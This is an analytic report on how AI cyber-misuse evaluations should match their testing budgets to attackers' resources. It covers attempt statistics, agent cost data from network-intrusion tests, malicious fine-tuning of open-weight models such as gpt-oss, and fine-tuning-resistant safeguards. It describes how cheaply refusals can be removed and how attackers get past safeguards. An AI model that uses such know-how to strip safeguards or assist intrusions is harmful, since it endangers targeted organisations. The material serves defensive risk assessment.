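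For Anthropic's novice, the conversion gives a correct but nearly useless figure. Suppose the novice reads 30,000 words of the model's answers every working day for a year. At RAND's ratio of about four tokens for every three words, that comes to 10 million tokens, a fifth of what the gang uses in one attempt. At $5 per million tokens, the year costs $50. Even if the model also does a hundred times as much hidden reasoning, computing is a minor expense. Evaluators need to match a year of a beginner's time, including the practical work. Ten beginners working for five weeks would be a poor substitute, because one person working for a year can fail and still have months to try something better.

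### Why equal attempts give little assurance

If evaluators accept the estimate of 1,600 attempts, run that many themselves and see no success, they have still learned little about whether the gang would fail.

Let p be the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and assume that it is the same for everyone and that attempts are independent. The chance of seeing no success in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p, written p_max, is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

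(1 − p_max)ⁿ = 0.05.

If p were higher than p_max, the evaluators would have had a more than 95% chance of seeing at least one success. For large n, p_max is roughly 3/n, or about 0.19% for 1,600 attempts.

An attacker who makes m attempts at that rate has a chance of at least one success equal to

1 − (1 − p_max)ᵐ = 1 − 0.05^(m/n).

When m equals n, the result is 95%. A clean test with as many attempts as the attacker will make is therefore compatible with a model that would almost certainly give the attacker a success. To bring the attacker's chance down to 5%, evaluators need 0.05^(m/n) = 0.95, which gives

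n/m = ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 ≈ 58.

| Evaluator's attempts, as a multiple of the attacker's | Attacker's chance of success that a clean test cannot rule out |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 78% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 58 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |

For the ten-person group, the evaluators would need 58 times 1,600 attempts, or about 93,000. In the worked example the group pays $62.50 per attempt, so at that price the evaluators would have to spend $5.8 million running the model, nearly six times the group's entire budget.

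p_max is a pessimistic value, and the true rate is probably lower. Suppose instead that the evaluators considered every value of p from 0 to 1 equally likely before the test. After n failures, the attacker's average chance of succeeding within m attempts is m/(n + m + 1), which is about 50% when both make the same number of attempts. To reduce that chance to 5%, evaluators would need to make about 19 times as many attempts as the attacker. They could make fewer if they had strong independent reasons to think the model incapable, but those reasons would need their own evidence.

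The right target also depends on the harm. A 5% chance that somebody makes a pandemic pathogen is too high, but the same chance that one gang gets into one company may be tolerable, since gangs already break into companies without AI.

Evaluators have sometimes made the opposite mistake and allowed too few tries. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* quotes the company's admission that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as best-of-N (taking the best of several answers). Murray and colleagues want to measure consistent performance, so they prefer to count a benchmark task as solved only if a model solves it on the first try. They treat a score based on three tries as a slight overestimate, but it would underestimate what a model could do for an attacker who can make 1,600 tries.

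### When attempts are not independent

The factor of 58 assumes that every attempt is a fresh draw with the same odds. Real attempts often share a problem. If a badly configured tool stops the model from reading its own output, 1,600 failures may contain little more information than one. A standard formula for correlated samples gives a rough idea of the damage. When the correlation between attempts is r, n attempts are worth about

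n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. With a correlation of only 0.01, the 1,600 attempts are worth about 94. However many more the evaluators run, the total can never exceed 1/r, or 100. Past that point, they would learn more from a different scaffold or a different team than from another thousand runs.

Attackers can also improve as they go, at least until defenders notice them. A gang that studies why its first 200 attempts failed will have better odds on the next 200. Evaluators who run a fixed script 93,000 times do not measure this improvement.

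Targets also differ in how vulnerable they are. Suppose a model can always break into one company network in a hundred and never into the other 99. Evaluators who attack one simulated network 1,600 times will most likely never get in, while a gang that tries 300 companies has about a 95% chance of getting into at least one. Evaluators therefore need varied targets as much as they need many attempts, because repeated attacks on one network only measure how well the model does against that network.

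Breaking a task into steps can reduce the number of attempts that evaluators need. In the models that Murray and colleagues built, an attack succeeds only if every step does. If an attack has five steps and the model completes each one 20% of the time, it will complete all five in one attempt out of 3,125 (0.2⁵). Evaluators would need about 9,400 full-length runs without a success to establish that the rate is no higher than that. They could instead test each step separately, starting the model at the beginning of the step and running 100 short tests, or 500 in all. They could then calculate that a gang with 1,600 attempts has about a 40% chance of success, even if they had never seen a complete attack.

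This method assumes the steps are independent, but Murray and colleagues point out that once an intruder has found a way to move from one machine to another, the same trick may work again, so later moves become easier. Multiplying the rates would then understate the danger. It would also miss an attacker who found a route that skipped a step.

### Secret budgets and bigger prizes

The conversion starts with the attacker's total budget, which is hard to estimate for states. RAND collected some clues. Press reports say that US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, and the US Department of Defense set aside at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020. North Korea allegedly spends $400 million to $800 million on such operations, and the director of the FBI has implied that China has more than 175,000 hackers.

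These are totals for whole programmes, so they show only what a state could afford. North Korea's alleged spending would pay for 40 to 80 operations at the top of the OC4 range, but it would not cover a single $1 billion operation, even one spread over a year. Nobody knows how much of such a budget would go into working on one AI model. The experts RAND consulted also agreed much less about what OC4 and OC5 attackers can do than about the lower tiers.

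Even an accurate figure for spending would understate a state's resources. RAND gives the example of an exploit for the Chrome browser that might cost $500,000 to buy or develop. A state that already has it can reuse it for very little. Evaluators with the same $10 million as an OC4 operation would have to buy everything the state has accumulated over the years. A fairer conversion would include the cost of replacing the attacker's tools, data and staff, which is harder to estimate than the cost of one operation.

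Criminals may spend more when they stand to gain more. Murray and colleagues' OC1 tier allows for spending of up to $1,000, and they cite as examples a man who diverted $470,000 in invoice payments and a couple who diverted $2.8 million. With returns like those, the fraudsters would surely have spent more if it had made them more successful, so presumably there was little for them to buy. A capable AI model changes that, because it lets an amateur turn money into skilled work. Profiles based on what attackers spent before they had such models could therefore set budgets too low for attackers who have them.

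### Counting the attackers

Each tier describes one operation, but a released model faces many attackers at once. RAND estimates that the top cyber-capable nations can carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year. Published counts of attackers are rare, but Anthropic estimated in its 2024 policy that about ten non-state groups have state-level resources or backing and can develop novel attacks.

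The number of attackers matters because it feeds directly into the evaluator's budget. Suppose a government will tolerate extra harm of R dollars a year from a model. There are N gangs, each launches k attacks a year with the model's help, and each success does H dollars of damage. The highest acceptable success rate is then

p = R / (N × k × H).

If R is $5 million and 50 gangs each make 20 attacks, with each success causing $500,000 of damage, the acceptable success rate p is 1%. If each attack corresponds to one attempt at the test task, evaluators need about 300 attempts with no successes to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. If there are really 500 gangs, the acceptable rate falls to 0.1% and evaluators need about 3,000 attempts, because the required budget grows in proportion to the number of gangs.

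Experts disagree more about this kind of number than about most others. Murray and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity experts to estimate how AI would change each factor in one ransomware scenario, let them discuss their differences, and asked again. The estimates varied much more for the number of attackers, the number of attacks and the damage than for the chances of success. They also varied more as the experts considered more capable AI.

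The team also tried using language models as simulated experts. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion paper, includes instructions for the models to give a minimum and a maximum and to allow for the time people lose fixing an AI model's mistakes. The simulated experts' probability estimates were close to those of the human experts, but they often predicted much smaller increases in quantities and were more confident overall. Evaluators most need help with quantities, so this is a reason for caution about using simulated experts to fill in the missing numbers.

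Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures for now, but some broader results are useful. In seven of the nine scenarios, attackers using 2025 AI systems posed a higher total risk than attackers without AI. All four factors contributed to the increase, and AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, or the reverse. An evaluator therefore cannot safely choose one tier and assume that the others matter less.

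### Tools that attackers share

The tiers treat each attacker as working alone, whereas real criminals buy from one another. Several of the scenarios Murray and colleagues modelled depend on this trade. In one, a small OC2 group tricks employees into installing software that steals their passwords, then sells the access. In another, an OC2 group buys stolen passwords and goes straight to taking data. The OC3 ransomware gangs are affiliates, meaning they attack with ransomware that another group supplies. A gang that wants to knock a bank's website offline can rent hijacked computers to do it.

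Each buyer of a fine-tuned model pays only a fraction of its development cost, as with a subscription to a commercial scaffold. If 500 amateurs each pay $1,000 for a model that someone has fine-tuned for hacking, they have jointly financed $500,000 of development, although each of them is still in the OC1 tier. If somebody publishes the model, amateurs can use it without paying for it.

Evaluators can allow for this by estimating adaptation and deployment separately. The adaptation budget, which covers fine-tuning and scaffolds, should match that of the richest group likely to sell or publish its work. The deployment budget, which covers running the model against a target, can match that of the attacker who uses it. Estimates for amateur attackers would mostly exclude state tools, because states have little reason to sell them, though such tools can leak.

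In the worked example, this would mean testing for an OC1 amateur with a model that a ten-person group had adapted using 22,000 GPU-hours and most of its 87 staff-weeks. The amateur's own $1,000 would pay for 16 attempts at $62.50 each. To show that one amateur's chance of success is at most 5%, evaluators would need about 930 attempts with no successes, costing around $58,000. Adapting the model would cost them far more, at $100,000 for chip time plus well over a year of skilled work, but they could use the same adapted model to test for every attacker who might buy it.

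## How much capability does a small attacker budget buy?

The hobbyist at the bottom of RAND's scale of attackers can spend up to $1,000 on an operation, which is more than a success costs in several published hacking tests. These prices don't apply to biological or chemical weapons, because hacking is unusual in that a model can often check immediately whether its work succeeded.

### Eight hours of chip time

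*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* gives an imagined attacker eight H100-hours of computing, worth less than $36. The ten-person group in the previous section had 44,000 H100-hours. The imagined attacker has no expert advice and no stronger model to learn from, so any improvement has to come from its model's own attempts and from knowing which ones worked.

The researchers tested Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, an open-weight programming model from Alibaba, on capture-the-flag challenges from a competition for high-school students. In these challenges, contestants attack a prepared target to find a hidden piece of text. The researchers dropped ten unsolvable challenges and kept 54 for practice and 36 for the test. With an existing scaffold and up to 20 rounds of interaction per attempt, the model had an average success rate of 0.58 on a single attempt. They then tried five ways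 to improve its performance.

| Method | When the attacker pays for it | Usable if the attacker gets only one try |
|---|---|---|
| Making repeated attempts | During the attack | No |
| Allowing more rounds within an attempt | During the attack | Yes, but the model cannot undo mistakes |
| Rewriting the prompt after each failure | During the attack | No |
| Fine-tuning the model on its own successes | Beforehand | Yes |
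| Having the model redesign its scaffold's workflow | Beforehand | Yes |

Within the eight hours, the success rate rose by more than 40% relative to the baseline, from 58% to above 81%, or from about 21 of the 36 challenges to 29 or more. Part of the gain comes from more generous scoring. The baseline allows one attempt, while the improved score counts a challenge as solved if any of several attempts succeeds. That is the right score for an attacker who can keep trying, but it is too high for one who can't.

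To measure the effect of repeated attempts, the researchers normally ran each challenge 12 times. If c of those runs succeed, the chance that a random choice of k runs includes a success is

1 − (12 − c choose k) / (12 choose k).

A challenge that the model solves in 3 of 12 runs has a success rate of 25% on one attempt and about 75% on four. Across a set of challenges, each further attempt adds less, because the model rarely or never solves the challenges that remain. The researchers cite a curve that often fits this pattern, exp(−a × k^−b), where k is the number of attempts and a and b are positive. If the success rate across the set is 58% on one attempt and b is 0.5 (an invented value), the rate reaches 76% after four attempts, 87% after 16 and 93% after 64.

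Rewriting the prompt after each failure worked better than retrying with the same one. The model read the record of what it had done and wrote new advice for the next attempt, which took only one extra step. Evaluators who only repeat the same prompt would miss this gain.

Fine-tuning needed very little data. The team trained the model for five passes on 33 successful runs from the practice challenges, after which it consistently beat the original on the test set. Training for ten passes made the model's attempts too similar to one another, so repeated attempts helped less. The redesigned workflows also raised the score, although results varied a lot between versions.

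The exact percentages matter little now. The model is old, the challenges were school-level, and with only 36 of them, each is worth nearly 3 percentage points. A model that starts at 58% also cannot improve by more than 72%, so the test could not have revealed a much larger gain. The researchers deliberately kept the budget small and left out web browsing, hand-written hints and reinforcement learning, all of which a real attacker might use. But they showed that someone without expertise can improve a model's results for a small sum.

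Developers' tests at the time mostly missed this. The researchers looked at assessments of commercial models by OpenAI, by Anthropic, and jointly by the UK and US governments. All three allowed repeated attempts, but only the joint government one varied the number of rounds, and none used the other three methods. The researchers recommend that evaluators at least increase attempts and rounds until the score stops rising, and show that it has stopped.

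### Targets that can be reset

An attacker who has copied a program onto a private computer can restart it in the same condition as often as the budget allows, and nobody will notice the failures. The Princeton-led team calls this kind of target non-stateful. A login page that locks the account after several wrong passwords is stateful, because each failure changes what the attacker can do next.

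If an attempt costs c dollars and succeeds with probability p, an attacker who can keep resetting the target will spend c/p dollars on average before succeeding. At $10 per attempt and a 2% success rate, that comes to $500. If the target allows only one try, the attacker's chance stays at 2% no matter how much money is left. The attacker can raise that chance only by preparing beforehand.

Preparation is the expensive part, because an attacker who fine-tunes a model or redesigns its workflow has to collect practice tasks and then run many trials to check that the new version is better. The Princeton-led team found that on a small budget, most of the added risk came from methods used during the attack, which usually require a target that can be reset. A hobbyist therefore comes closest to matching a rich attacker when the target is a copied program, and is much further behind when it is a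 live network that people are monitoring.

Attackers can sometimes get around this limit by studying a live target and building a copy to practise on. Many companies also run the same software, so an attacker may find a weakness in a private copy and then need only one attempt against each company. Evaluators should ask whether the attacker in their threat model could build such a copy before deciding how many attempts to allow.

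Evasion also matters, because an attacker who isn't detected can keep trying. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all of its smaller tests of network attack and vulnerability research, up from 94% and 85% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In its evasion tests, Astra scored 52% and Sol 51%. Progress on targets where mistakes have little consequence may therefore not mean equal progress on targets where a mistake can expose the attacker.

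### Success at two dollars per challenge

*Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, July 2026) repeated this kind of measurement with recent models and harder tasks. The researchers used Cybench, a set of 39 challenges from four hacking competitions, and ran each challenge three times. Most models had a cap of $2.10 per run. To see what a smaller budget would have bought, the researchers used the run records to count a challenge as solved only if the model had finished before reaching the lower cap.

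| Model | Cap per run | Success rate | Runs refused | Reported cost per solved challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | $2.10 | 94.1% | 7 of 117 | $1.16 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | $2.10 | 86.4% | None | $1.45 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $2.10 | 79.5% | 10 of 117 | $1.31 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.10 | 76.2% | 5 of 117 | $3.18 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | $0.80 | 76.1% | None | $1.03 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | $2.10 | 65.8% | 39 of 117 | $1.43 |
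| DeepSeek v4 Pro | $0.75 | 43.9% | None | $3.78 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $2.10 | 9.4% | 106 of 117 | $0.42 |
| Claude Fable 5 | $2.10 | 0% | 117 of 117 | No successes |

The last column divides the cost of all three runs by the number of challenges a model solved in an average round. GPT-5.5's 117 runs cost $42.47 and about 110 succeeded, so each successful run cost only about 39 cents.

On Cybench, an extra $1.30 per run raised DeepSeek v4 Flash's success rate by 10 percentage points. GPT-5.5 gained much less from the higher budget cap because it had solved most of its challenges before reaching the lower one. An evaluator comparing a poor attacker with a rich one would therefore find a real difference with DeepSeek v4 Flash but hardly any with GPT-5.5.

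The low scores near the bottom of the table mostly reflect safeguards. Kassianik and colleagues counted refusals as failures, and Claude Fable 5 refused every run before using any tools. GPT-5.6 Terra solved 77 of the 78 runs it did not refuse, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved all 11 of its non-refused runs. Both might have done worse on the challenges they refused, if those were harder. But the results suggest a few dollars would have been enough to solve most of Cybench if an attacker could get past the refusals. DeepSeek v4 Flash never refused, so an attacker using it would not need to get past any.

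These costs cover only tokens, not the labour of choosing a target and setting up the tools. Cybench's challenges are also public, so their solutions may have been in the models' training data. Extra spending does not help with every security task. When Kassianik and colleagues had DeepSeek v4 Flash use a company's records to investigate past intrusions, doubling the spending cap from $2.10 to $4.20 raised its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%.

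### What longer attacks cost

Competition challenges are short compared with a real intrusion. AISI found that the tokens an agent needs grow roughly as a power of the time a skilled person would take, with an exponent between 0.7 and 1.0. A task that takes a person ten times as long therefore needs about five to ten times as many tokens, and a week's work can require billions.

Even so, single runs have been cheap. In its March 2026 study, AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per run. The average run cost around $10, and none cost more than $60. Irregular's runs in the same study cost under $1 for easier challenges and up to $20 for most hard ones, though a few approached $100.

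The Last Ones, AISI's simulated 20-hour attack on a small company network, cost somewhat more. According to *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?* (2026), which draws on AISI's data, the best run by Claude Opus 4.6 used 100 million tokens, cost about $80 and took around ten hours. The model completed 22 of the 32 steps. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32.

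One commentator estimated that a Mythos attempt cost $12,500, too much for a hobbyist or even for RAND's lone professional, who has up to $10,000. *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* explains that this was a ceiling because the estimate charged all 100 million tokens at $125 per million, Anthropic's price for text that the model writes. Text that the model reads costs $25 per million, so the total at that rate would be $2,500. An agent on a long task mostly rereads its own earlier work, so the true cost was probably much closer to the lower figure. Evaluators who want to know which attackers could afford a run should record what they paid for it.

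AISI has also found a cheap attack on a real system, its own cloud research platform. One model discovered how an ordinary user could reach other people's data through a chain of weaknesses, which AISI has since fixed. The tokens for that discovery cost under £150, and those for the whole project cost less than £1,000. In another part of the project, staff time was a larger burden than tokens, because AISI needed its most experienced engineers to separate the important reports from the rest. A hobbyist could afford the tokens but might not have the judgement to sort the reports.

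### The cheapest success and the best score

Irregular has proposed judging whether an attack is worth an attacker's money by its cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. This cost is high at very small token budgets because almost every attempt fails. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again when extra tokens mostly prolong runs that have already gone wrong. AISI and Irregular both saw this dip on difficult challenges, and AISI suggests that evaluators could use it to choose a budget without overspending.

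That works better for some targets than for others. In the invented example from the first section, the success rate was 5% at 2 million tokens and rose by 5 points with each doubling. The average cost per success is lowest, at $7.50, when the attacker spends about 2.7 million tokens per attempt. Each attempt then costs 54 cents and succeeds about 7% of the time. At 128 million tokens, the model succeeds 35% of the time, but the average cost per success rises to $73.

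An attacker who can reset the target would choose the smaller budget and keep trying, but one who gets a single try would pay $25.60 for the 35% chance. If the evaluators stop at the dip, they will measure 7%, below the example's danger threshold of 22%, and wrongly conclude that the second attacker is harmless. They can avoid this by reporting the cost per success for targets that can be reset, and the success rate at a much larger budget for those that can't.

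### A hardened network for $168

The most striking result on cost comes from AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026), which describes a test on the hardest simulated network the institute has built. Zero Energy imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. Unlike AISI's earlier simulations, it has no weak route planted for models to find. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the network's design had also been through a security review.

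The costs and times appear in Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The model succeeded in all twelve runs, which gives 95% confidence that its success rate under these conditions is at least 78%, since 0.78^12 is about 0.05. At the median price, the twelve runs would have cost around $2,000 in total. AISI probably spent more on Zero Energy itself, which took five months to design, build and secure.

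Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes several conditions that helped the models. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards. The network had automated security controls, but no security team was watching or responding. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no login details but effectively started like an intruder who already has a foothold. But the models also had no internet access, and AISI regards the result as a minimum for what they can do.

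The absence of defenders matters most for judging a real attack. A model in Zero Energy could make mistakes for 15 hours without anyone shutting it out, so its success rate there doesn't predict its chances on a network where it gets only one try. The setup error makes it harder to know what getting in from outside would cost. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

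The safeguards determine who can get the $168 price. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter protections than the version AISI tested, and it reserves a more permissive version for approved security users. An ordinary attacker would have to get past those protections, steal the weights or wait for an open-weight model of similar ability. In AISI's 2025 evaluations, open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the best closed ones, and in July 2026 AISI reported that the gap had narrowed. If the 2025 gap applied to GPT-6.2 Astra, an open-weight equivalent would appear between May and September 2027. But AISI cautioned that its July result did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the most recent jumps in ability.

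### When the attacker's wealth changes the verdict

Let b* be the smallest budget at which an attacker with a given level of access can make a model dangerous on some task. Every attacker with that access and at least b* to spend can do the same. Matching the evaluation budget to a state's rather than a criminal's therefore changes the verdict only if b* is more than the criminal can spend and no more than the state can.

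For GPT-6.2 Astra in Zero Energy, b* is at most a few hundred dollars. A hobbyist's $1,000 would pay for about six runs at the median price. The evaluators don't need to decide whether their token budget should match a gang's or an intelligence service's, because the model succeeds on either. The attackers still differ in whether they can get a version without safeguards, stay hidden from defenders, and use what they steal. Those differences deserve more of the evaluators' attention than a further increase in tokens.

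The same is true of shorter tasks that the best models have nearly mastered. The longest tasks in AISI's narrow cyber suite would take a person up to 12 hours. In May 2026, AISI reported that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded at these almost every time, even with a cap of 2.5 million tokens. A state's budget could hardly raise success rates that are already so high.

An attacker's wealth matters much more when scores are still rising at the largest budget tested, as they were in AISI's simulated network attacks. On AISI's narrow tasks, the latest models' scores were still rising at budgets above 100 million tokens.

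AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million, so using 25 times as many tokens raised its success rate by 25 percentage points. If that pattern continued, reaching 80% would take another 25 × 25 = 625 times as many, or about 31 billion tokens per attempt. At roughly 85 cents per million, the price that *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* reports for AISI's 100-million-token runs, each attempt would cost about $27,000. A hobbyist or a lone professional could not afford that, but a gang with $1 million could. With a threshold of 80%, evaluators would therefore call the model safe if they matched the professional's budget but not if they matched the gang's.

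Nobody has shown that the pattern holds that far, and an attacker might run out of time before running out of money. At the speed of the Opus 4.6 run, 31 billion tokens would take more than four months unless the attacker could do parts of the work in parallel. A state would face the same delay, so its extra wealth would help only if it could divide the task or improve the model beforehand.

Evaluators cannot yet say what b* is for some harder targets. Irregular found no successful attacks by GPT-6 Astra against fully hardened targets, and GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, although AISI thinks it might have done so with more time, more tokens or different prompts. To tell whether a larger budget would help in such cases, AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking when extra computing stops letting a model solve harder tasks.

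A capability that only rich attackers can afford can soon become affordable to others. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, might have needed a rich attacker's budget to solve Zero Energy, if it could do so at all. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra was solving it for $168. Evaluators with a fixed budget should therefore spend little on tasks that a model already solves cheaply and save long runs for the hardest tasks it still fails.

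## Can evaluators imitate a well-funded attacker who holds the weights?

Tests such as Zero Energy measure a model as its developer trained it. An attacker who holds the weights can change the model, so published or stolen weights are the hardest case for evaluators. The attacker works on private computers, where the developer cannot filter requests or close an account, and can keep working for years.

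Removing a model's refusals is the cheap part of imitating a well-funded attacker. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an early experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, for less than $200 in computing. Evaluators should therefore assume that attackers will remove the refusals, and try to find out how much more dangerous further training could make the model.

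A thief would probably keep stolen weights private, but anyone can download published weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) sorts the people who might misuse published weights into ordinary users, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and well-resourced actors with means comparable to an AI developer's. Ordinary users can rely on the other groups' work. *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* (Casper, 2025) reported about 7,000 models on Hugging Face that people had explicitly fine-tuned to have no safeguards.

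The developer of a hosted model can respond to an unexpected danger by updating filters, revoking access or shutting the model down. Zhang (2026) points out in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that none of these measures work once people have downloaded the weights. Open-weight models are also not far behind the best closed ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well at hacking as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier.

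### OpenAI plays the attacker

OpenAI has published the fullest attempt to imitate a well-funded attacker who holds the weights. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it tried to make the model as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) calls this malicious fine-tuning. OpenAI left out AI self-improvement because the model was far below the company's High threshold in that area and a little extra training was unlikely to change that.

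The researchers imagined an attacker who knows machine learning, has good infrastructure for reinforcement learning (training by rewarding successful results), can collect specialist data, and has a seven-figure dollar budget for chip time. The attacker cannot build a comparable model from scratch. To imitate this attacker, the researchers used the reinforcement learning system that OpenAI uses for its commercial reasoning models.

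This attacker is richer than the ten-person group in the earlier conversion, which had $200,000 for computing. At the same assumed price of $4.50 an hour, even $1 million, the bottom of the seven-figure range, buys about 220,000 H100-hours. That is about a tenth of the 2.1 million H100-hours that OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports for gpt-oss-120b's original training run. Anthropic's old 1% rule would have allowed only 21,000 hours, or about $95,000.

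The profile becomes slightly inconsistent at the top of the range, because an attacker with $9.9 million could afford the chips to repeat the whole training run, which would cost about $9.5 million at that price. Only a lack of expertise and data, or the cost of failed experiments, would then stop the attacker from building a similar model.

Zhang proposes describing attackers by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time horizon. OpenAI's profile is fairly clear about technical skill, infrastructure and money, but it doesn't specify a team size or time limit. The money figure is the attacker's assumed budget rather than a record of what OpenAI spent, and an auditor would need both to apply the matching rule.

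### What the training added

The researchers first trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests, which cut its refusal rate to nearly zero with little or no loss of general ability. For biology, they then trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialist data, including extra material on finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, its weakest area. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges.

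They compared the results with OpenAI's closed model o3 and the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. In the biology tests, they used a helpful-only version of o3 to approximate what an attacker might get by jailbreaking a closed model.

| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with the open-weight models | Compared with human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
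| Hard-to-find biological knowledge | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 | Above a strong individual expert (63%), below the experts' consensus (80%) |
| Long answers on biological threats | Worse | No clear difference | Above the expert score (about 20%) |
| Mistakes in published lab protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 | Below the median expert (42%) |
| Mistakes in unpublished lab protocols | Worse | Clearly better | Below a strong expert (36.4%) |
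| Professional hacking challenges | 3 points worse | Not compared | No human score |
| Simulated networks, without hints | Both solved none | Not compared | No human score |

Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browser. The original model scored zero on the long answers because it refused to give them. Letting several copies of the model vote on an answer, a common way to use extra computing power, did not help on the two biology tests where the researchers tried it.

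In cybersecurity, the training made little difference. The original model never refused these tasks, so the researchers had no refusals to remove. The browser provided useful information only about 4% of the time. Three other approaches, including training on successful runs by a stronger model, each added at most four percentage points. Most failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management and giving up too early.

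An attacker could also keep trying. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. They thought a rich attacker might be able to make that many attempts against a target that can be reset, such as a copy of public code.

### Why OpenAI released the model

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b had not reached the High threshold even after this training. It based this conclusion mainly on the comparison with o3, which OpenAI had already rated below High. If the fine-tuned model is no better than o3, it should be below the threshold too.

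Much of the comparison depended on one benchmark, the test on published lab protocols. OpenAI had asked METR to review the method, and METR (2025) noted that o3 had already beaten the expert baseline in the other three biology evaluations. On a separate set of tests by SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, the fine-tuned model performed about as well as o3 on average.

The same threshold may also not be appropriate for both models. Tse and colleagues argue that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower capability level than a hosted one, because its developer cannot control how people use it. The open-weight model roughly equalled o3, so even a slightly lower threshold might have changed the verdict.

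OpenAI's other reason for release was that gpt-oss added little to what attackers could already download. On most biology tests, at least one existing open-weight model came close to the fine-tuned version. The researchers did no malicious fine-tuning on the rival models and so probably underestimated them, which made the comparison cautious in that respect. When the project began, the strongest open-weight rival was DeepSeek R1, and SecureBio found gpt-oss generally better. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out during the project, and OpenAI's own follow-up tests showed that they had caught up with gpt-oss.

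Wallace and colleagues warn that such comparisons can justify a series of releases that together reach a dangerous level. If each developer may exceed the best open-weight model by two points, ten releases can raise the best score by 20 points, though no single release seems important. Comparison with open-weight models doesn't help when someone steals the best closed model, because no equivalent is available to download.

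### What the outside reviewers changed

METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang reviewed a draft of the study and made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11 of them, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers marked as urgent. It added training data on debugging protocols, tried a stronger scaffold in the cyber tests, and reported refusals separately from other failures. It also wrote the benchmark of unpublished protocols, because a model might have seen the answers to a public test during training.

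OpenAI rejected three urgent recommendations. The first was to let the model pick the best of several attempts in every evaluation, but OpenAI expected this to add little. The second was to drop the published-protocol test from the decision because it captured real laboratory work imperfectly. OpenAI kept the test, saying it provided a signal no other test did. The third was to estimate how much an open model could add by answering questions that closed models refuse. OpenAI replied that closed models already answered nearly all of its test questions.

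METR's remaining complaint was about the threshold. It had asked which scores would put a model in the High category, and OpenAI answered that it had set thresholds internally beforehand but did not disclose them. So outsiders can see how hard OpenAI tried and roughly what the model scored, but they cannot check how close the model came to the threshold.

The terms of the review also limited what METR could find. OpenAI accepted only recommendations that it could carry out in 14 business days with data it could obtain. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve METR's published account, although METR says its conclusions did not change. The review did not consider attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. It also did not consider the possibility that a biology start-up would retrain the model extensively for its own purposes and publish the result,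 which could give attackers a better model even if the start-up intended no harm.

### How much fine-tuning a safeguard can withstand

If a developer could build safeguards that survive fine-tuning, attackers would need a larger budget to make the model dangerous. Researchers usually measure this resistance in training steps, each of which adjusts the weights once on a small batch of examples. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that attackers could consistently undo earlier safeguards within several hundred steps. Tse and colleagues note that some methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge have failed after fine-tuning on only ten unrelated examples.

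O'Brien and colleagues tried to keep models from learning dual-use biology, which can serve both legitimate research and weapons, by filtering text about it out of the training data. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the filtered data, and general ability did not suffer. The models withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the researchers had removed, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards could withstand.

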